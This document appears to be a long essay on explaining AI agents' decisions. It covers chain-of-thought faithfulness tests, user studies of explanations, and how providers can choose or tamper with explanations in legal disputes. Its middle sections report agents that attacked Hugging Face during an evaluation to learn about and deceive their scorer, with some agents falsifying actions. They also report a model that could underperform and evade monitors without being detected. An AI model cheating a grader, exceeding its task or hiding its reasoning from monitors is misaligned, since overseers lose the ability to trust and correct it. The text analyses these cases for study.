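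A readable policy also needs readable inputs. The robot's rule is clear because it refers to a low battery, an urgent parcel and a blocked door. If the robot had only a camera, another network would have to decide whether the door was blocked. The rule would explain why the robot recharged after the network classified the door as blocked, but an engineer investigating a wrong classification would need to explain the network too.

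## Explanations that language-model agents give of themselves

Many current agents run on language models, neural networks that produce text, so they can put their own decisions into words. An engineer who wants to know why such an agent acted may not need a surrogate or a saliency map, because the agent has often already written pages of reasoning and will give reasons when asked. These accounts are easy to read and usually sound sensible, but they can do so even when the agent reached its decision in some other way.

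### Before the action and after it

Before it acts, a language-model agent usually writes a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that leads up to the action. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the process in two steps:

c ~ M(· | x)

y ~ M(· | x, c)

The model M first produces a chain of thought c from the input x, then produces its answer y from both. The chain of thought can therefore help cause the action, which the *Frogger* sentences could not. But because the second step also uses x directly, something in the input can change the answer without passing through the chain of thought. It can also steer the chain of thought towards a conclusion without being mentioned there.

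An explanation that a language-model agent gives after acting cannot have caused the action. The model produces it mainly from the record of what it read, wrote and did, and a different model with the same record might give an equally good explanation. The explanation may still be right, as a colleague's guess about someone's motives may be, but nothing ensures that it describes the computation that led to the action.

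Both kinds of text sound plausible because language models are good at producing explanations like those a person would give. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian research institute Amii, compares a model's written reasoning to the explanation a tutor might give a student, which describes a way to solve a problem but not necessarily how anyone actually solved it.

### Planting a cue

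The main test of a chain of thought plants an influence that the researcher knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biases to their prompts, for example by arranging the correct answers to the worked examples in a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

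*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from two sets of exam-style problems. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more often because they led to reward, but its chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

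The delivery robot shows what a failed test means. Suppose a language model controls the robot and, with a full battery, an urgent parcel and a clear door, it delivers. Somebody adds a note that the shift manager would recharge now. The robot recharges, after writing that the charge might not last the whole route. The note alone changed the decision, so by the duality between the two kinds of set it belongs to every sufficient reason for recharging. The written reasoning leaves it out and so cannot guarantee the decision, because everything it cites was equally true when the robot delivered. (This assumes that the robot always acts the same way on the same input. Many language models don't, and some switches happen by chance.)

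The omission is also a flaw by Miller's standard, because the note is the unusual cause that an observer would want to hear about. The robot's reasoning might still justify recharging if the route really is long.

A pass is less informative than a failure because it shows only that the explanation mentions the one influence the researcher planted. The explanation may still omit others.

### Results on newer models

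Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the models' chains of thought acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Most of these rates are well above Anthropic's, but the comparison is uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

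Young also searched the texts for words that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence of the hint and then suppress it. But final answers may omit the hint simply because they are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

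Asking the model whether the professor's opinion influenced its answer would not show whether it did, because the hint is still in the record and the model could answer yes either way. A researcher would also have to ask the same question in cases where the model was given the hint but kept its original answer, and check that it answered no.

Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

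Agents get much of their information from tools, such as an email search, so exam questions are a poor model of their work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 downloadable models in a more similar setting. In one scenario, the model receives a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information that reveals the user's politics. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. This test is stricter than the one with the professor, because the chain of thought must state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just mention the user's politics.

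Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model adopts the preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

Silent adoption is the share of all answers that follow the preference when the decision to do so isn't stated in the reasoning. For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the decision is stated in the reasoning for 60 percent of those, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. In all 15 models, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because silent adoption became more common when the information came from the user, so the change was hardly an improvement.

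### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava object that the cue test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A network performs a vast number of operations simultaneously, so any account of its computation in sentences must leave most of it out. Many chains of thought that fail the cue test pass other tests of faithfulness; in some models, more than half do. The shift manager's note might have prompted the robot to look for reasons to recharge, and the worry about the route might then have led it to do so. The text would describe the second step accurately but omit the first.

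This is a fair defence of the text as a partial record. It works less well if the text is meant to explain why the robot recharged, because the missing step is the one that led it to recharge.

Researchers have also tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied greatly from task to task. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the text, or it may have corrected an inserted mistake.

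All these tests compare outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests therefore measure a model's consistency rather than its internal workings. The argument applies to chains of thought and other written explanations. The door-first and label-first robots pose the same problem, since they behave identically and differ only internally.

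### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows how much people may have to rely on an agent's own words. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

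Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board of their own. It used AI systems to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several motives, and these were among the labels:

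| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figures in the first two rows are too close to show whether the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer or to steal answers. When each agent was assigned one main motive in the same analysis, the motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and getting solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR had no time to check the labels in detail and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

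The agents' actions are better evidence. They had already worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, so stealing answers would have gained them little. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent much of the next two days on ways to deceive the scorer, which is hard to explain unless they were acting on the belief they had written down.

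The evidence has several weaknesses. METR's analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. The model's analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious. The other 95 percent or so of the agents were copies of an internal OpenAI model that METR could not question because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique and no sign that agents were inclined to alter their chains of thought.

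Under the logical standard, an explanation must identify which facts guaranteed that an agent joined and which changes would have stopped it. We cannot tell this from the labels, because all 100 agents had joined. If the agents that stayed out were equally curious about the scorer, curiosity does not explain why the others joined. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 percent soon took part, so being on the board predicts joining quite well without reference to motive. A better test would put copies of the model in a sealed simulation, tell some of them that nobody will check how they got their answers, and compare how many attack. METR could not run this test because it did not have access to the model.

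Miller would ask what the attack is being contrasted with. "They wanted to learn about the scorer" helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of how the test worked, rather than some other company. It doesn't explain why they attacked rather than giving up. A better answer to that is in the reasoning of one agent, which recognised that the attack was out of bounds but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". To prevent another attack, OpenAI needs to know why the agents didn't give up, because the next group may have a different goal.

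By the argumentative standard, METR's conclusion has to hold up against rival explanations. It holds up well against the suggestion that the agents wanted answers, because they already had them. The suggestion that many agents had no definite aim is harder to dismiss, since METR itself reports that they often lacked a clear idea of how the attack would help. The passage it quotes from an agent that became a leading coordinator is about finding other agents' hidden logs and doesn't mention the scorer. None of this affects whether the attack was justified, and many agents had themselves acknowledged that it was outside their task.

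Strict faithfulness would require evidence of what happened inside the network when each agent decided to join, and a transcript cannot provide that. I think METR's account of the agents' goals is credible for the group, but much less so for any one agent.

### Evidence, or the agent's reasons

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that chains of thought can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The cue tests support at least the claim that they are not sufficient, since a person who reads a chain of thought as a list of the agent's reasons will sometimes miss the reason that mattered.

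In a 2025 paper described by Gizmodo, researchers including several from OpenAI called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. For this purpose, a chain of thought only has to reveal bad behaviour often enough to be worth reading, even if it doesn't list every cause of a decision. The Hugging Face transcripts plainly met this standard, since agents wrote openly about cheating.

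How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's chain of thought seems to depend on the task. Gema and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers tailored to a user's preference. Given one tailored answer and one from the comparison group, it scored the tailored one higher 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Access to the chain of thought improved this by only one or two points when the preference came from the user, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points in every condition. But shading an answer to please someone takes much less planning than breaking into a company over several days, and an agent that has to work out a plan in writing will probably leave more of it for others to read.

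OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra suggests a similar limit, reporting that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

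These findings come mostly from tests in which Astra was told to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it normally does. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

The text could also become less useful if models can reason without it. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of the looped transformer, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly. They worried mainly that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in a form that people could not read at all.

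For now, readers of chains of thought have to be careful about what they infer from omissions. METR found that agents wrote about evading human detection only rarely and weakly, but warns that its searches could have missed clearer cases. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that the measure covers only what the model writes down. A later model may therefore score lower because it thinks about its graders less often or because it has stopped writing about them.

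## Whether accurate, preferred and useful explanations coincide

Experiments suggest that the explanations that are accurate, the ones people prefer, and the ones that help people understand an agent are often not the same. A designer who aims for one of these qualities may therefore not get the others, so the disagreement between human-oriented and formal standards matters in practice. The experiments are easier to compare if we distinguish four effects that an explanation can have on a person.

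| Effect | How researchers usually measure it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | People rate explanations or choose between them | Whether the explanation is true, or helped them |
| Trust | People rate how far they trust the agent | Whether the agent deserves it |
| Understanding | People predict what the agent will do, or describe its rule | Whether they would be right in other situations |
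| Performance | People make decisions with the agent's help, and researchers count the correct ones | Whether the explanation made the difference |

Researchers also ask people how well they think they understand an agent. Their answers can differ widely from how well they predict it.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Forward simulation is a common test of understanding. People see some of the agent's decisions, then use the situation and the explanation to predict new ones without seeing the agent's answer. Their score is the share of correct predictions. If general knowledge doesn't help with the task, anyone who scores clearly above chance has probably understood something about how the agent decides.

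Two people can get the same score with very different misunderstandings. Suppose the technician who heard only that the delivery robot's battery was low predicts that it will recharge whenever the battery is low and deliver otherwise. A second technician hears the sufficient reason "low and blocked" and predicts that the robot will recharge only when both conditions hold, although a sufficient reason guarantees nothing about other states. Each technician predicts the robot's action correctly in seven of the eight states.

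The first technician makes only one error, and because of it he was repairing the robot when it drove off. The second wrongly expects the robot to leave when the battery is low, the parcel can wait and the door is clear. The robot will stay, so this error does a technician no harm. If the researcher tests them only on states 1 and 2, both technicians get full marks.

In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people change the situation so that the agent decides differently. Decision-changing sets should help most with this test, and sufficient reasons with forward simulation.

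### Explanations that are partly wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used forward simulation to test how accurate an explanation has to be. In the study, 200 people predicted whether an AI would label each of a series of jagged curves A or B. Every curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, among random rises and dips of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the label. Participants learned the AI's answer after each of the first 20 predictions but not after the last 20, and only the last 20 counted.

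There was in fact no AI. The researchers had generated the curves and labels themselves, so they knew exactly which part decided each label and could move the highlight away from it by a set amount. Each participant saw highlights with one of four levels of accuracy:

| Share of the highlight in the right place | People | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
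| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give a score of 50 percent. Compared with fully accurate highlights, those with 70 percent accuracy lowered the score by about 15 percentage points, and those with 55 percent accuracy lowered it by about 17. Reducing accuracy from 85 to 70 percent also lowered understanding, by about 8 points. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of nearly 15 points to a gain of nearly 2. The researchers found no further drop between 70 and 55 percent and could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

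Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding falls once accuracy drops below some threshold between 100 and 70 percent. At 70 percent accuracy, people were already close to guessing and had little understanding left to lose, so the flat curve below that point doesn't mean that they tolerate further errors.

The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully accurate highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights, nobody got more than 15 right. Accurate highlights therefore seem to have been necessary for doing well at this task, but they were far from enough. One reason may be that the highlights, like a saliency map, showed where to look but not what mattered there, which was whether the shape was a peak or a valley.

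People's ability to predict the labels also did not always match their ability to describe the pattern. Of the 23 successful predictors, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some of them may have learned the pattern but been unable to describe it, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. Others may have learned to use the highlights without working out the rule. In the 85 percent group, 17 people named the right pattern, but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 labels correctly.

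Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they predicted. In the fully accurate group, 59 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 percent in the 70 percent group and 37 percent in the 55 percent group. When the highlights were fully accurate, higher ratings correlated weakly to moderately with better predictions (0.28 to 0.43). At the other accuracy levels, most of the correlations were near zero. A developer who relies on such ratings would learn the least from them when the explanations are inaccurate, which is when a warning would be most useful.

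Earlier researchers found no clear link between the accuracy of saliency maps and how well people could predict a model's behavior. But they compared different explanation methods, which also vary in appearance and complexity, and used photographs that people could interpret without help. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by varying only the position of the highlight on meaningless curves. Their result is good evidence that large inaccuracies can matter, but they tested only one kind. A SHAP score with a misleading sign, for example, might do more damage than a highlight that is slightly out of place. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor one is worse than none.

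### Rules, weights and scores

The form of an accurate explanation can also affect what people learn from it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared decision trees with weights, which show how much each feature counts towards a decision. Both were surrogates for a small neural network that used six features to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers replaced the category names with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that prior knowledge would not help, and chose examples in which each surrogate agreed with the network 90 percent of the time.

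Each of the 340 participants saw trees, weights or a mixture of the two. They made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory. In another 40 trials, they tried to change the network's decision by altering one feature. These were the clearest differences between trees and weights:

| Task | Trees | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushroom types with the explanation on screen | 78.7% | 65.6% |
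| Predicting wine types from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Changing the decision about a wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Neither trees nor weights were better overall. Mushroom edibility depends on combinations of features, which suit a tree, whereas wine quality is closer to a weighted sum. When the tree disappeared from the screen, people's accuracy fell by 11 points for wines and 15 for mushrooms, while people given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. This difference matters more for a technician in a warehouse, who may have to rely on memory, than for an engineer at a desk, who can look at the tree again.

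The last row of the table is surprising, because a tree states the exact threshold at which its decision changes. However, that threshold can differ from the network's. Participants who had seen trees made smaller changes to the wines, and such changes can cross the tree's threshold without crossing the network's. A surrogate that agrees with a model in nine cases out of ten may still be wrong about where the model's decision changes, which is what counterfactual questions are about.

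The experiment probably overstates how well both forms of explanation work, because it excluded another 300 people who failed a screening test on their understanding of the interface and the explanations. The results therefore describe roughly half of those who tried to take part.

The same researchers found clearer benefits from importance scores in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), an experiment in which 335 people predicted a model's decisions about wines, forests or incomes. Some saw signed scores from LIME or SHAP, which show which way each feature pushes the decision. Others saw the scores without signs or no scores at all. People who could see signed scores while predicting did better than people who had never seen any.

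That advantage is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. In a preliminary study, every participant who saw signed scores compared or added up the bars on each side and chose the label with more support. Since SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, a person can work out the decision this way without knowing anything about wine or the model. The highlighted curves didn't help in this way because peaks and valleys were highlighted identically.

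But people who had trained with either kind of score also did better after the scores were removed, so they had evidently learned something they could apply to new cases. However, when unsigned scores were shown, a strategy that ignored them was the best fit for 22 to 35 percent of sessions, depending on the dataset.

### Recognising an agent's goal

The wine and curve examples involve single decisions, but a reinforcement learning agent acts to collect reward over time. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether people could identify such an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and then ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

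For each question, 100 participants saw a moment in a game and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose one of the four goals. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for helping people understand the goal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
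| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People found the sentences about as helpful as the videos, although they were right little more than half as often with the sentences. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, even though the forecasts came second for accuracy. A designer who chose between forecasts and sentences by asking users would pick the sentences, which were less informative.

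Confidence in individual answers was no more reliable. Participants were confident or very confident in nearly half of the answers they based on saliency maps, but fewer than a quarter of those answers were correct. With the sentences, only 21 percent of the 48 answers in which people were most confident were correct. With the videos, more confident answers did tend to be more accurate.

The videos and forecasts did better partly because of the question asked. They show what happens over many steps, whereas the sentence and the saliency map concern only the next action and might do better on a question about that action. The saliency maps could also be faithful despite their chance-level result, since a map may correctly mark the pixels that influenced a move without revealing what the move was for.

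The scores for the forecasts depended heavily on one goal. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, but they scored close to chance on the other three. The experiment asked only four questions per explanation and had no attention checks, so its scores are imprecise and support only a rough ranking.

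The videos helped people most even though they gave no reasons, probably because people could see what the agent did next and infer a purpose. This fits the human-oriented view that people readily understand behaviour through goals. It also shows that an explanation's usefulness for one question is a poor test of whether it gives reasons.

### Preference, confidence and trust

Winikoff measured preference and trust separately in an experiment on the answers his algorithm produces. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations of what the system did, another contrastive explanations, and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for all six situations. Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust,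 leaving 104, or about 35 per group.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 compared with 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. But people didn't consistently prefer contrastive explanations, and the groups that received them didn't rate them as better or closer to the right level of detail. Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

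| Situation | Explanation people preferred | Confidence that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 2 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 3 | Full | Higher with none than with full |
| 4 | Full | Higher with none than with full |
| 5 | No clear preference | No clear difference |
| 6 | No clear preference | No clear difference |

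In situations 3 and 4, people who compared the explanations preferred the full ones. But those who had received full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than those who had received none. People's stated preferences are therefore a poor way to predict how an explanation will affect them.

Winikoff suggests that some contrastive explanations assumed the wrong foil. In situation 3, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which someone wondering about the timing would want to know. This supports Miller's advice to ask people for the foil where possible.

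It is less clear why a full explanation would lower confidence. Winikoff speculates that the cause was length or complexity. He also cites an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explained them, perhaps because they already knew what the explanations contained. A longer explanation also gives readers more to disagree with. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these possibilities.

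The evidence against full explanations is also limited. Winikoff writes that these reduced trust compared with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant differences were in answers to the question about correct behaviour, in two of the six situations. Because the groups had about 35 people each and there were many comparisons, I would want to see the result repeated before advising anyone to withhold explanations.

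More trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. Winikoff describes his systems as trustworthy, so greater trust in them was appropriate. But an explanation that would raise trust in any system, trustworthy or not, would have scored just as well. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right.

A test of warranted trust has to include bad decisions. A researcher could show people the delivery robot recharging in state 2 and setting off towards a blocked door with a full battery. Good explanations would raise their confidence in the first decision and lower it in the second. Explanations that raised confidence in both would be persuasive but not much use to someone who has to decide when to intervene.

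### Decisions made with an AI's help

Better predictions and warranted trust should lead to better decisions, but the experiments above can't establish that they do. The curves did not come from a real classifier, and misjudging a wine had no consequences for participants. Winikoff's participants read descriptions of robots but did not use one. Only the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment involved agents that had learned to act over time, and its participants were not responsible for what the agents did.

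Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effect sizes (measured differences) from 106 experimental studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 on how well people and AI systems decide together. They compared each combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone.

On average, the human-AI combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people alone were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. MIT Sloan (2024), announcing the results, reported that combinations often fell short on decision-making but showed more promise on creative work.

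This is a demanding comparison. Suppose a doctor is right 70 percent of the time, an AI 85 percent, and the two together 80 percent. The AI has helped the doctor, but the result still counts as a loss because the AI would have done better alone. For the pair to do better than either alone, the doctor must know when to overrule the AI, and a good explanation might help with that.

The average doesn't show whether explanations help, because it compares human–AI combinations with people or AI alone, not explained advice with unexplained advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same literature, addresses this more directly. Studies with explanations tended to find that the combination outperformed the better of the two alone when participants learned afterwards whether decisions had been right, and underperformed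 it when they didn't.

This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that people need some knowledge of how a model's predictions relate to the truth before an explanation can help them rely on the model appropriately. But the studies differed in many ways besides feedback, and the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. Feedback does not guarantee learning either. In the experiment with the highlighted curves, everyone received feedback during training, but only the group with fully accurate highlights clearly rose above chance in that phase.

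Human-AI combinations show no sign yet of improving with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the average with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps considerably with that of the earlier, smaller estimate, so the difference is only weak evidence that the loss has grown.

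### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most methods have never had even a simple test with people, according to Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original total, had tested an explanation on people.

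The figure depends heavily on the search terms. To count as a possible human study, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "User study" was not an accepted combination, so the search would miss the work of Baer and colleagues, whose abstract describes a user study with 200 people. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, so 0.7 percent is only a minimum. The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on ordinary users may be unnecessary.

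Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 percent. But reviews in which researchers read the papers have found higher rates. One that Suh and colleagues cite covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five included an evaluation with users. Towers and colleagues cite another, which found user studies in 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. About a fifth seems more realistic for these groups of papers, which still leaves most explanation methods untested on people.

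It may be more worrying that in 109 of the 237 relevant papers that did use such phrases, nobody had tested the method on people. Some authors claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, and others had only compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier.

Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many studies recruited students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security experts. Some researchers asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Others asked them to choose between the method's explanation and one with obvious grammatical or logical errors. A method could pass either test without helping anyone predict what an agent will do.

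## Explanations in disputes and under the law

A bank that explains why it refused a loan may lose money if the customer uses the explanation to challenge the refusal. In the experiments on how people use explanations, nobody lost money when a participant recognized a bad one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting adversarial when the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests, and cooperative when they share a goal, as when developers look for faults in their own model. Research papers mostly assume cooperative settings, while legal debates are mostly about adversarial ones.

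Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are unsuitable for disputes. People want an explanation so that they can trust the decision-maker, contest the decision or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. Reputation gives some protection against false explanations between people who deal with each other regularly, because a speaker who misleads others loses their trust. But a bank may explain a refusal only once, to a customer who cannot test the explanation.

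### Several explanations for one decision

The bank does not have to lie. Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so every method relies on choices that somebody could reasonably have made differently. In a dispute, the bank makes them:

- It chooses the method. When the researchers explained one prediction about a person's income, SHAP gave a high score to age, while a method called DiCE gave its highest score to capital gains.
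- It chooses among the results. In a set of German credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- It chooses the model. Two models of diabetes agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- For methods such as SHAP, it chooses the reference data, which are the cases that the method compares with the one in dispute.

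Suppose the delivery robot recharges in state 2 and an urgent parcel arrives late. The company must compensate the customer if it let the battery run low, but not if she left her door blocked. A full battery or a clear door would each have led to a delivery, so the company can truthfully cite the door alone. It can also support this answer with SHAP scores by choosing the reference data:

| Reference data | Battery low | Door blocked | Parcel urgent |
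|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states | +5/12 | +7/24 | −1/12 |
| The four states with a low battery | 0 | +3/8 | −1/8 |

Both calculations are correct. The company could defend the second as comparing like with like, although it guarantees the battery a score of zero.

The customer would learn little by inspecting the scores. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to diagnose breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

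### Changing explanations without changing decisions

A provider can also tamper with the model so that an explanation method gives a misleading result. Many of these methods test a model on altered inputs, including some unlike any real case. The provider can change how the model responds to these unrealistic inputs, which alters the explanation without affecting any decision about a real person.

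The robot shows how this is possible. Suppose it never gets an urgent parcel while its battery is low. Two of the eight states then never occur, and the company can program any action for them. The table gives the SHAP scores for state 1, with all eight states as reference data, and the sufficient reasons:

| Action in the two states that never occur | Battery low | Parcel not urgent | Door blocked | Sufficient reasons |
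|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge only if the door is blocked | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | low and not urgent; low and blocked |
| Always recharge | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | low |
| Always deliver | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | low and not urgent |

The robot behaves the same way in the warehouse in all three versions, but the parcel matters as much as the battery in one version and not at all in another.

An examiner might find deliberate tampering by reading the code, but Bordt and colleagues think it would be much harder to object to an ordinary design choice that happens to produce convenient explanations. If a bank picks one of two equally accurate models, an examiner has no obvious grounds for insisting on the other.

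### Whether stricter standards would help

Having to give a sufficient reason would limit what the company could say about the late parcel. The only sufficient reason in state 2 is "low and blocked", so the company would have to mention the battery. In general, a provider could not leave out any fact whose change alone would have changed the decision, because such a fact belongs to every sufficient reason. It could still leave out a fact that has a substitute, such as either the parcel or the door in state 1.

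As the table shows, tampering can change sufficient reasons too. Requiring the guarantee only for states that can occur would prevent this here, because "low" would then be the sufficient reason in all three versions. But in a dispute, the company should not decide alone which states can occur. The customer also needs access to the model, or an expert who has it, to verify a guarantee.

Letting the customer argue back would help only if she had the relevant facts. When the company blames her door, she needs to know that the robot's battery was low and how its policy works before she can reply that it would have delivered on a full battery. A customer who sees only what the company discloses is in a much weaker position than the adversary in the sepsis debates, which could choose from the same patient facts as its opponent.

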